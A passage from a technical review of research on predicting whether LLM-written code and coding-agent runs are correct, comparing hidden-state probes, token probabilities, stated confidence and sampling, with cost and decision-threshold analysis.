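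The fitting data mattered even more on BigCodeBench. Averaged over all settings, directions fitted on BigCodeBench picked the correct program 52% of the time, compared with 35% for directions fitted on MBPP+. Directions fitted on a set of model-written tasks picked it 22% of the time, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing.

Ribeiro and colleagues suspected that irrelevant differences were part of the problem. Each pair used to fit the direction combined a benchmark's reference solution with a model's failing attempt, and the two could differ in algorithm, variable names and style as well as correctness. So they paired each reference solution with a mutant, a copy with one small change such as `==` to `!=` or a deleted statement, and kept only mutants that failed the tests. If irrelevant differences had been adding noise to the direction, these pairs should have reduced it.

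| Benchmark | Fitted on mutants, tested on new mutant pairs | Fitted on mutants, choosing from four candidates | Fitted on model attempts, choosing from four candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 83.3% | 19.6% | 56.7% |
| HumanEval | 71.6% | 47.6% | 52.8% |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | 25% |

The directions separated new mutants from their originals well, but on BigCodeBench they picked the correct candidate less often than guessing would. Part of the drop came from using the layer that best separates mutants, which isn't the one that best ranks independent programs. Choosing the layer on BigCodeBench itself raised the accuracy from 19.6% to 32.9%, but a gap of about 24 percentage points remained.

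Recognising a damaged copy of a good solution is a different task from judging a program that someone wrote independently, but a general correctness direction should work for both. These results suggest that each direction instead captures whatever separated the two groups of programs used to construct it.

The mutants may be easy to recognise because the change looks out of place in code that otherwise reads naturally. A model's own mistakes would lack that sign, since it usually generates tokens to which it assigns high probability. Miglani and colleagues provide some support for this. They compared failing mutants with passing mutants that had the same kind of edit, so the presence of an edit could not distinguish the two groups. The AUROC was 0.67 on MBPP+ and 0.69 on HumanEval+. However, their model was DiffuCoder, which writes code by repeatedly revising a partly masked text, so the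 comparison with Ribeiro and colleagues' 83.3% is only suggestive.

The directions fitted on model attempts may also look better than they are. In those pairs, the correct program was always the reference solution and the faulty one always came from a model, so the directions could partly detect the benchmark authors' style. Ribeiro and colleagues found some evidence against this when they had a model rewrite some mutants without changing their behaviour. This added a difference in authorship, but accuracy on BigCodeBench stayed at 19.0%. However, these rewrites started from the reference solution, so they may have kept much of its structure. Pairs in which the same model wrote both programs would be a cleaner test. Campos and colleagues fitted LAT on such pairs, and its within-problem AUROC on new languages was no higher than 0.64.

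A direction fitted on correct and incorrect answers could also be tracking the model's own judgement of those answers. Correctness and judgement are hard to separate because models are usually right about the answers they accept. To separate them, *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) collected correct answers that a model confidently rejected and wrong answers that it confidently accepted. Lu fitted directions on maths problems and tested them on questions about film actors, and the reverse, with four models. In all eight tests, the directions tended to rank the accepted wrong answers above the rejected correct ones (AUROC 0.57 to 0.87).

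Lu did not test code and deliberately selected cases of conflict. But if code probes behave the same way, they will be least useful on the faulty programs that a model wrongly accepts, which is where a second opinion matters most. The value probe for verdicts may have the same weakness, because it is trained only on programs where the model's verdict and the tests agree.

Another way to test what a correctness direction represents is to push a model's hidden states along it. If the direction represents how to write correct code, pushing towards "correct" might improve the output. Miglani and colleagues tried this on DiffuCoder. Pushing towards correct programs lowered the pass rate from 43.3% to 38.8%, and pushing the other way lowered it to 29.8%. Random directions left it at about 42.9%. The researchers suggest that a single direction is too coarse to repair code, because one faulty program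 needs a different boundary condition and another needs a new algorithm.

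## Can the success of a coding agent be predicted?

The methods described so far judge code that a model writes in one go. A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, searching a project, editing files and running commands, often for dozens of steps before it submits a patch. For an agent, the goal is to predict whether the whole run will succeed, which usually means that the final patch passes hidden tests.

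Small risks of error add up over a long run. If each of 50 steps had an independent 2% chance of an error that the agent never repaired, only about 36% of runs would succeed. But agents also get feedback that a model writing a single program doesn't. In *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Uncertainty Quantification of AI Agents*, Vazhentsev, Mazanov and colleagues (2026) point out that a failing test can expose an error in code the model generated with high confidence, while passing an incomplete set of tests doesn't prove that the patch is right.

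More steps also provide less evidence than their number suggests. An agent that has misread the issue may be equally sure of itself at every step. Vazhentsev and colleagues show that if the confidence scores of *K* steps all have correlation ρ with one another (among runs with the same outcome), they are worth only

K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent scores. With a correlation of 0.2, 50 steps are worth 4.6, and no number of steps is worth more than five. A method that adds up the 50 scores as if they were independent would overstate the evidence almost elevenfold.

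### Asking before, during and after the run

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested stated confidence on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of issues in real software projects that typically require changes to several files. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks. A second agent built on the same model then estimated the chance of success. It could read the project's files but couldn't run tests.

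Before the run, this second agent had only the issue and the project. During the run, it gave estimates after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished patch, once with an ordinary prompt and once with an adversarial prompt to look for bugs.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that succeeded | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate after the run | 73% | 77% | 61% |
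| AUROC, before the run | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC, ordinary review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC, adversarial review | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| ECE, before the run | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| ECE, ordinary review | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| ECE, adversarial review | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

All three models were as overconfident about whole runs as earlier models were about single programs. Reading the finished patch didn't help them tell successful runs from failed ones, and their AUROC was slightly higher before the run than after it. The difference could be due to chance, because each model had only 22 to 35 successes. For GPT, the 95% intervals were 0.50 to 0.75 before the run and 0.46 to 0.70 after it.

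Confidence usually fell as a run went on, but the drop did not help predict failure. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% to 17% between the first and last checkpoints, and slightly more in runs that succeeded than in runs that failed. GPT's ECE improved from 0.32 to 0.19 over the same period, but only because its average estimate moved closer to the success rate, and its AUROC stayed at 0.53.

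In a smaller test on 25 tasks, the models' estimates were too high whether they rated their own patches or another model's, so a preference for their own work does not fully explain their overconfidence. GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own.

### Telling the reviewer to find bugs

Under the adversarial prompt, the reviewer had to identify edge cases, failure modes and gaps before estimating the chance that a patch was correct. In one task, a one-line patch added a missing identifier to the list of fields that a book search fetches, but the patch failed. The ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of being correct, while the adversarial reviewer found that another function would still leave the field out of the response and gave it 25%.

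This prompt gave the lowest ECE for all three models, but for GPT it only made the reviewer more pessimistic in general. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on successful patches and 12 on failed ones. Applying Platt scaling to the ordinary reviews worked far better, with an ECE of 0.01 compared with 0.30. (Since the AUROC was only 0.58, the corrected estimates were probably all close to 35%.)

The prompt may have added real information for Gemini and Claude. Their estimates fell by 18 and 16 points on failed patches but only 5 and 8 on successful ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. Even with this prompt, the published Brier scores imply negative skill scores for all three models: about −0.36 for GPT, −1.97 for Gemini and −0.32 for Claude.

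A more elaborate prompt had a similar effect on newer agents. In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026), a model splits the claim that a run succeeded into smaller claims, finds evidence for each in the record of the run, rates each claim separately and multiplies the ratings. The test used runs by GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and MiniMax-M3 on 306 of the harder tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python issues.

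With the open model Qwen-3.8 27B as the judge, multiplying its ratings of individual claims instead of asking it directly improved the ECE from 0.18 to 0.09 but worsened the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.57. Multiplying ratings lowers confidence whether or not the judge has found a fault. Three claims rated at 90% each give 73%, which is also the share of these runs that succeeded. The method's Brier score of 0.20 is about what a constant forecast of 73% would get.

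### Probing agents on short tasks

In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) used hidden states instead. They ran three open models with 6.7 to 14 billion parameters on InterCode, a set of interactive tasks in which an agent has up to ten turns to write Bash commands (200 tasks), query a database in SQL (1,014) or complete a short Python function (971).

The main probe takes the final layer's hidden state at the last token of each action, just before the command runs. It averages these vectors over the run, reduces the average to 64 numbers with principal component analysis, and applies a logistic regression. It skips the final "submit" command so that it can't learn from how a run ends.

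The strongest baseline was a logistic regression on 48 features of the token probabilities, such as how they change between steps. Each cell gives this baseline's AUROC, followed by the probe's.

| Model | Bash | SQL | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 0.74, 0.81 | 0.74, 0.84 | 0.66, 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.58, 0.70 | 0.80, 0.84 | 0.68, 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 0.70, 0.65 | 0.73, 0.79 | 0.65, 0.78 |

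The probe performed best in eight of nine cases, with an average lead of 0.06 over all nine. In the other case, a second white-box method, which measures how far the hidden states move between steps, did best (0.73). Based on the Brier scores, the probe's skill ranged from 0.04 to 0.31, so it always beat the base rate, unlike the stated estimates in Kaddour and colleagues' study. However, the probe was trained on labelled runs of the same benchmark, while those estimates involved no such training.

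Each model attempted each task only once, so the probe may be detecting which tasks are hard rather than which attempts succeeded. Mammen and colleagues don't report how well a probe like Di Cicco's, which reads only the task description, would do. They also didn't test the probe on a new benchmark or compare it with the models' stated confidence.

### Reading the state of the program

*Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (Silva, Tu and Monperrus, 2026) studies agents working in full repositories. Two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Laguna-XS.2, attempted all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and all 731 in SWE-bench Pro up to ten times each, producing 22,714 runs with a median length of 52 steps.

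Silva and colleagues tested the program after every edit and labeled each hidden state with the program's test result at that point. They then trained logistic regressions at five layers, keeping all runs of a task in the same data split. The table shows the AUROC at the best layer.

| Property of the current program | Laguna, Verified | Laguna, Pro | Qwen, Verified | Qwen, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
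| Parses or compiles | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Passes all tests | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Fails fewer tests than at the start | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Fails a test that passed at the start | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.79 |

The probe for passing all tests also worked on the benchmark it wasn't trained on. For Qwen, the best AUROC was 0.78 when the probe was trained on Pro and tested on Verified, and 0.77 in the other direction. For Laguna, the figures were 0.67 and 0.65. These probes lost less performance than most of Klassert's did between LiveCodeBench and BigCodeBench, but Pro and Verified are more alike, since both consist of repository issues and the agents used the same software for both.

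The probe could achieve part of these scores just by detecting how far a run has progressed. Every run starts with a program that fails its tests, so all hidden states before the first successful edit have the label "incorrect". This shortcut would work on both benchmarks. The only control was to shuffle the labels, which removes this pattern along with every other one. A baseline that uses only the step number would show how much of the scores the shortcut could explain.

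Silva and colleagues also trained probes to predict the test results the agent's program would get some steps later. For Laguna on Verified, the AUROC for predicting whether the program passes all tests fell from about 0.77 for the current program to 0.55 for the program 25 steps ahead. On Pro, it fell from 0.82 to 0.65. They conclude that agents represent future programs about 25 steps in advance.

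The evidence for that is weak because agents rarely edit. Laguna's median run had two edits on Verified and four on Pro, in about 55 steps, so the program is often unchanged 25 steps later. On Pro, the AUROC was still about 0.60 at 50 steps, which a probe could achieve by recognising easy tasks. A better test would include only cases where an edit changes the result in between.

### Hard tasks or failing attempts?

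*Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li et al., 2026) measured how much task difficulty can inflate such scores. The study used 147,002 published runs of coding agents in four combinations of model and agent software, with several attempts at many of the tasks. A predictor that used only the success rate of other attempts at the same task reached a pooled AUROC of 0.97 in the largest collection, but its within-task AUROC was necessarily 0.50.

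They then tried to predict success from the first 20,000 tokens of each run, by which point 88% of the runs in the largest collection had executed a test. The predictors included counts of the agent's actions and a small language model trained to rank successful attempts above failed ones. For attempts at the same task, the AUROC was about 0.50, or chance level, in every case.

A weak signal appeared later. In the largest collection, the within-task AUROC was 0.54 at 40,000 tokens and 0.56 at 60,000, when only 23% of the runs were still going. Even at the end, the share of the reference patch's changes that overlapped with the agent's edits had an AUROC of just 0.62.

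With a limit of 75,000 tokens per task, Srinivasan and colleagues compared letting every run continue with restarting the doubtful, lower-scoring half at 20,000 tokens. Restarting led to fewer solved tasks in all four settings (41.5% against 46.2% in the largest collection), because it discarded runs that often would have succeeded.

Training an agent's stated confidence on its results may have the same limit. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) tested this training on agents in text games. The training helped the agents predict which tasks they would fail, but not which attempts would fail.

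All of these predictors used text or actions. Hidden states might distinguish successful attempts from failed ones earlier, and Silva and colleagues' data, with up to ten runs per task, would allow a direct test of this.

### A small model that checks each action

A prediction about the next command may be useful even when the outcome of the whole run is uncertain. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (Grotov and Malykh, 2026) uses a small "draft" model to predict whether a command will run without an error. If the risk is too high, a gate blocks the command and prompts the agent to plan again.

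The draft model, Qwen3-4B, reads the agent's text and computes the probability it would have given each token. The method then calculates 50 features over the last three steps, such as average surprise and entropy, separately for the agent's reasoning and its commands. A logistic regression turns these features into a probability. Once trained, the method needs only text from the agent and token probabilities from the draft model, so it is black-box for the agent and grey-box for the draft model.

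Training takes more. Grotov and Malykh used 10,000 runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B, with about 327,000 labelled actions, to adapt the draft model to the agent's style and fit the regression. On SWE-bench Verified, the AUROC for predicting errors was:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Agent's stated confidence | 0.57 |
| Agent's mean token probability, last step | 0.68 |
| Draft model without training | 0.61 |
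| Draft model, reasoning and commands combined | 0.71 |
| Draft model, full method | 0.77 |
| 48 features of the agent's own token probabilities | 0.82 |

A draft model trained on Qwen's runs reached 0.69 on runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model, and one trained on Claude's own text reached 0.76.

The gate reduced errors and token use, but the agent also solved fewer tasks:

| | SWE-bench Verified | DA-Code (data analysis) |
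|---|---|---|
| Commands with errors | 21% → 15% | 14% → 6% |
| Tokens per task | −14% | −19% |
| Tasks solved | 49% → 44% | 64% → 63% |

The saving per solved task was only about 4% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with about 18% on DA-Code. The drop from 49% to 44% could be due to chance, since it comes from a single evaluation of about 500 tasks. But the gate may also have caused it by blocking test runs that would have shown the agent what to fix. The labels treat any command that returns an error code as a failure, and test commands normally return one when a test fails.

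### Comparisons on the same runs

Most of these studies compare methods within one family, or compare token probabilities with one other kind of signal:

| Study | Black-box signals | Grey-box signals | White-box signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues | Stated confidence | – | – |
| King and colleagues | Stated confidence, repeated verdicts, a second model's token probabilities | – | – |
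| Grotov and Malykh | Stated confidence, draft model | Token probabilities | – |
| Vazhentsev and colleagues | Stated confidence, results of tool calls | Token probabilities | – |
| Mammen and colleagues | – | Token probabilities | Hidden states |
| Silva and colleagues | – | – | Hidden states |

*Doomed from the Start* (2026), which uses probes on hidden states to stop failing agents early, comes closest to directly comparing white-box and black-box methods. It found that monitoring only the agent's behaviour was consistently weaker than using the probes, and that adding behavioural features to the probes didn't help. None of the studies in the table compares hidden states with stated confidence on the same runs. Repeated sampling is harder to include in such a comparison because each sample may be an entire run. *Proxy Confidence* (2026) also reports that agreement between samples stops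 being informative when an agent does nearly the same thing every time.

A fair comparison would also need to give black-box methods the results of the agent's commands. Vazhentsev and colleagues combined token probabilities with simple checks, such as whether a command ran and whether it changed anything. On DeepSWE, a software-engineering benchmark, this raised a ranking score from 0.02 to 0.21, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect.

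The same result suggests that scores that work on short tasks may not work on repositories. Token probabilities were a reasonable baseline on InterCode, but the probability of the agent's text alone was almost useless on DeepSWE. Mammen and colleagues' probe might weaken too. In a run of at most ten turns, a single database query can be most of the solution, so an average over all actions mostly reflects the final answer. In a repository run, the same average would mix a few important edits with dozens of searches and test commands.

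Vazhentsev and colleagues found that their method of combining signals transferred well between coding datasets, including from contest problems to SWE-bench. But that method uses token probabilities, stated confidence and command results, which have the same meaning in both settings. It is not yet known whether a direction in the hidden states also keeps its meaning. Finding out would require training the action probe on InterCode and testing it on repository runs by the same model.

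## What does each method cost, and which decisions can it support?

However accurate a method is, a team can use it only if they can get the data it requires and wait for the result. The table compares six methods: the five that Gros and Devanbu tested, and checking a program against tests that the model itself wrote.

| Method | Access to the model that wrote the code | Labelled programs | Extra computation | Extra delay |
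|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Grey-box | Enough for Platt scaling | Almost none | Almost none |
| Sampling | Black-box | Enough for Platt scaling | Five more programs | Little, if all run in parallel |
| Reflection | Black-box | Enough for Platt scaling | A second reply, about 400 tokens | The whole second reply |
| Probe on the generating model | White-box | About 1,000 | One small classifier | Almost none |
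| Probe on an auxiliary model | Black-box | About 1,000 | One pass through a local model, plus the classifier | That pass |
| The model's own tests | Black-box, plus a sandbox | Enough for Platt scaling | Writing and running the tests | Mostly the time to run them |

Platt scaling fits two parameters, so tens or hundreds of labelled programs may be enough. A team that only needs a ranking can skip it, and then the first three methods need no labels. A probe has far more parameters to fit. Gros and Devanbu's probe worked with roughly 1,000 labelled problems, and Campos and colleagues trained theirs on 512 passing programs and 512 failing ones. Line labels take more work to produce than program labels because they depend on repairs.

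Causal localisation takes more compute to set up. Campos and colleagues needed several GPU hours to learn each set of directions. Counterfactual simulation then needs 16 extra passes through the model for every program, which the value probe avoids.

### Time and money

In an editor, a delay of a few seconds can make a method unusable. Reflection can start only after the model finishes the code, but Gros and Devanbu suggest showing the code first and adding the confidence shortly afterwards. Programmers might accept this delay, since accurate highlights seemed to save them time in Vasconcelos and colleagues' experiment.

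*Code Is More Than Text* measured how long each method takes per HumanEval problem with Qwen3-14B. Token entropy took 2.3 seconds, tests written by the model took 3.1, comparing plans took 6.6, and comparing sampled programs took 7.1. The paper recommends entropy for autocomplete, and a combination of entropy, tests and plans where a delay is acceptable. If the times add up, that combination takes about 12 seconds, and the plans account for more than half of it. Since the plans added so little in the test with Qwen3-Coder, using only entropy and tests may be a better use of time.

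Sampling and reflection cost about the same for short programs. GPT-4o's programs in Gros and Devanbu's data averaged about 111 tokens, so sampling five more would take about 555 tokens, compared with 432 for a reflective reply. At Astra's price of $50 per million output tokens, given in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the samples would cost 2.8 cents and the reply 2.2 cents. For a program of 1,000 tokens, the samples would cost 25 cents, while the reply would grow mainly by one number per extra line. These figures leave out the reasoning tokens that a model like Astra generates before each answer, which could raise both costs a lot.

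For repository code, the input can cost more than the output. Suppose a request includes 20,000 tokens from other files. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) gives GPT-6.1 Sol's input price as $2 per million tokens, or 10 cents per million for input the service has already stored. The input for five extra requests would cost 20 cents at the full price but about 2 cents with stored input, including the storage surcharge. The generated functions, at 150 tokens each, would add less than a cent.

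Requests cost even less if they can wait. In a beta that began on November 17, 2026, OpenAI charges 30% less per token for some models if a request may take up to two hours, and 40% less if it may take up to eight. These discounts suit a team that samples programs overnight to decide what to test in the morning.

### Who can use which method?

According to OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, one API request can return up to 128 sampled replies, and the user pays for every token in them. A request can also return the log probability of each output token and of up to 20 likely tokens at each position. It has no option for returning activations, and not every model supports every option.

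The restrictions are tightest on the stronger models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove settings for temperature and token probabilities unless they have turned reasoning off, which some models don't allow:

| Model | Can reasoning be turned off? | Token probabilities and custom temperature |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | Not available |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Yes | Only with reasoning off |

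Turning reasoning off also changes the code the model writes. The probabilities would then apply to a program written without reasoning, which may be worse than the one the user wanted to check.

Access can change from one release to the next. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer reported getting some log probabilities from GPT-5.1, although OpenAI had not announced this, while other GPT-5 models returned an error. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol on November 17, 2026, and a team moving to them would need to check access again.

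An outside user of GPT-6 Astra can use reflection, sampling, a probe on an auxiliary model, and any method that runs the code. The user can't change the sampling temperature, which could matter because Valentin and colleagues detected more errors at higher temperatures. The user also can't see Astra's token probabilities, but can run the same text through a small open model and use that model's probabilities instead, as in Grotov and Malykh's work on agents.

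The operator of an open model can use every method in the table. If the software that generates the code doesn't save hidden states, reading them may take a second pass, as in Klassert's experiments.

A company that trains a closed model has the same access, and could run a probe on each program and return only the probability. Campos and colleagues note that probes already work as first-stage monitors in deployed systems. For code, however, outside users may gain little from this, since an auxiliary model did nearly as well in Gros and Devanbu's tests.

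### When is a line worth checking?

Suppose that checking a line takes one minute and always finds the fault if there is one, while a missed fault costs 20 minutes later. If the chance of a fault is *p*, skipping the line costs 20*p* minutes on average. Checking is worthwhile when

20p > 1, or p > 5%.

In general, the threshold is the cost of a check divided by the cost of a missed fault. If the check finds only half of all faults, the threshold doubles to 10%.

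If a line has a true risk of 10% but a method estimates 2%, the reviewer skips it, expecting to lose 0.4 minutes on average. The real expected loss is two minutes, twice the time needed to check the line. Over 100 such lines, the reviewer saves 100 minutes of checking but loses about 200 to missed faults.

An error of the same size can also be harmless. Suppose a team reviews every line with an estimated risk above 5%. If a line's true risk is 40% and the method gives 32%, the team reviews it either way. Expected calibration error counts errors at every level, but only errors that move a line across the threshold change the decision. The team should therefore check how many of the lines with scores near 5% needed editing.

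Calibration doesn't matter in the same way when the reviewer's time is fixed. Here a method gives four lines one fifth of their true risk:

| Line | True risk | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 6% |
| B | 20% | 4% |
| C | 10% | 2% |
| D | 2% | 0.4% |

With a 5% threshold, the reviewer should check A, B and C, for an expected total time of 3.4 minutes, including the small risk of skipping D. If the reviewer goes by the scores, they check only A, and the expected time rises to 7.4 minutes. But a reviewer with time for exactly two lines would choose A and B either way, because the order is the same.

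When some faults waste more time than others, deciding which code to check first requires probabilities as well as a ranking by risk. For example, a payment function with a 4% risk of a fault that would waste 100 minutes has an expected loss of four minutes. It deserves attention before a function with a 10% risk of a fault that would waste 20 minutes, where the expected loss is two minutes.

Estimates should also be compared with simply checking every line or none. Klassert's repairs changed 13.5% of the lines in Qwen3-Coder's programs and 1.4% of those in gpt-oss's. Given the times above, the best policy without estimates is to check every line from Qwen3-Coder, which takes one minute per line, and none from gpt-oss, which loses an average of 0.28 minutes per line. A perfect method would reduce these times to 0.135 and 0.014 minutes, saving 0.87 minutes per line for Qwen3-Coder and 0.27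 for gpt-oss. A real method would save less.

### Matching the measure to the decision

A method can be good at one of these decisions and useless for another, so a team should judge it by a measure that fits the decision:

| Decision | What the score has to do | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Which problems to test first | Rank programs for different problems | Pooled AUROC |
| Which of several programs to keep | Rank programs for the same problem | Within-problem AUROC |
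| Which lines to read in a fixed time | Rank the lines under review | AUROC over lines from the same program |
| Which lines to read, given the costs | Give accurate probabilities near the threshold | Brier skill score, and calibration near the threshold |
| When to decline to answer | Give accurate probabilities near the threshold | The same, plus the share of accepted answers that are correct |

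Campos and colleagues recommend P(True) as a strong baseline for choosing which problems to test in a new programming language, partly because it needs no labels. A probe that reads only the request can help even earlier, because a tool can use it to send hard problems to a stronger model before generating a first attempt.

These methods are poor at ranking programs written for the same request. A tool that has to choose one could instead score each program by the share of the others that behave the same way.

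The rule for checking a line also applies to declining a request. If passing a request to a person takes ten minutes and delivering a wrong program wastes 60, a tool should decline when the risk of error exceeds one in six, or about 17%. If its makers instead decide to decline the riskiest 10% of requests, the tool only needs to rank requests by risk. Having the model try again is a weaker alternative because it lowered the pass rate in all of Rakasi and colleagues' HumanEval tests.

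Some scores need further work before a team can set a threshold on them. The combined score in *Code Is More Than Text* is a weighted average of ranks, so a value of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90% chance of being correct. For this reason, the paper doesn't report a Brier score or calibration error. A team could apply Platt scaling, but it would also need a fixed set of earlier programs to rank each new one against.

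### When to run the tests

Campos and colleagues suggest using a low-compute score to decide which programs need a more compute-intensive check, though they leave evaluating this to future work. Whether it is worthwhile depends mainly on how long the tests take.

Suppose a team has 100 programs, each with tests that take three minutes, about the limit that Gros and Devanbu set when choosing RepoCod problems. Running all the tests takes 300 minutes, so testing only the half that a score selects saves 150. If a minute of waiting counts the same as a minute of work, and each fault that the skipped tests would have caught loses the team 20 minutes, using the score saves time overall as long as no more than seven such faults get through. Eight would lose the team 160 minutes, more than the score saves.

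If the tests take three seconds each, testing everything takes five minutes. Skipping half of the programs saves two and a half minutes, but a single missed fault loses eight times as much time. Running all the tests is clearly better unless the score almost never misses a fault.

Computing an uncertainty score also takes time. In *Code Is More Than Text*, comparing sampled programs took more than twice as long as having the model write tests and running them, so it would make little sense to use that comparison to decide whether to run quick tests. P(True), which needs one pass and a one-word answer, would be a better choice, as would a probe on hidden states that are already saved.

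A score is most useful when tests are slow or don't exist yet, or when running the code could do damage. It can then help developers decide which programs need a hand-written test or a careful reading.

An uncertainty estimate can also guide review after the tests have passed, but it needs updating first. Suppose a program has a 30% chance of being faulty, and the tests catch 80% of faulty programs and pass every correct one. The chance that the program is faulty and passes is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, and the chance that it is correct and passes is 0.7. After a pass, the risk is 0.06 / 0.76, or about 8%. A tool that kept showing 30% would send reviewers to code that is much safer than they would expect from its score.
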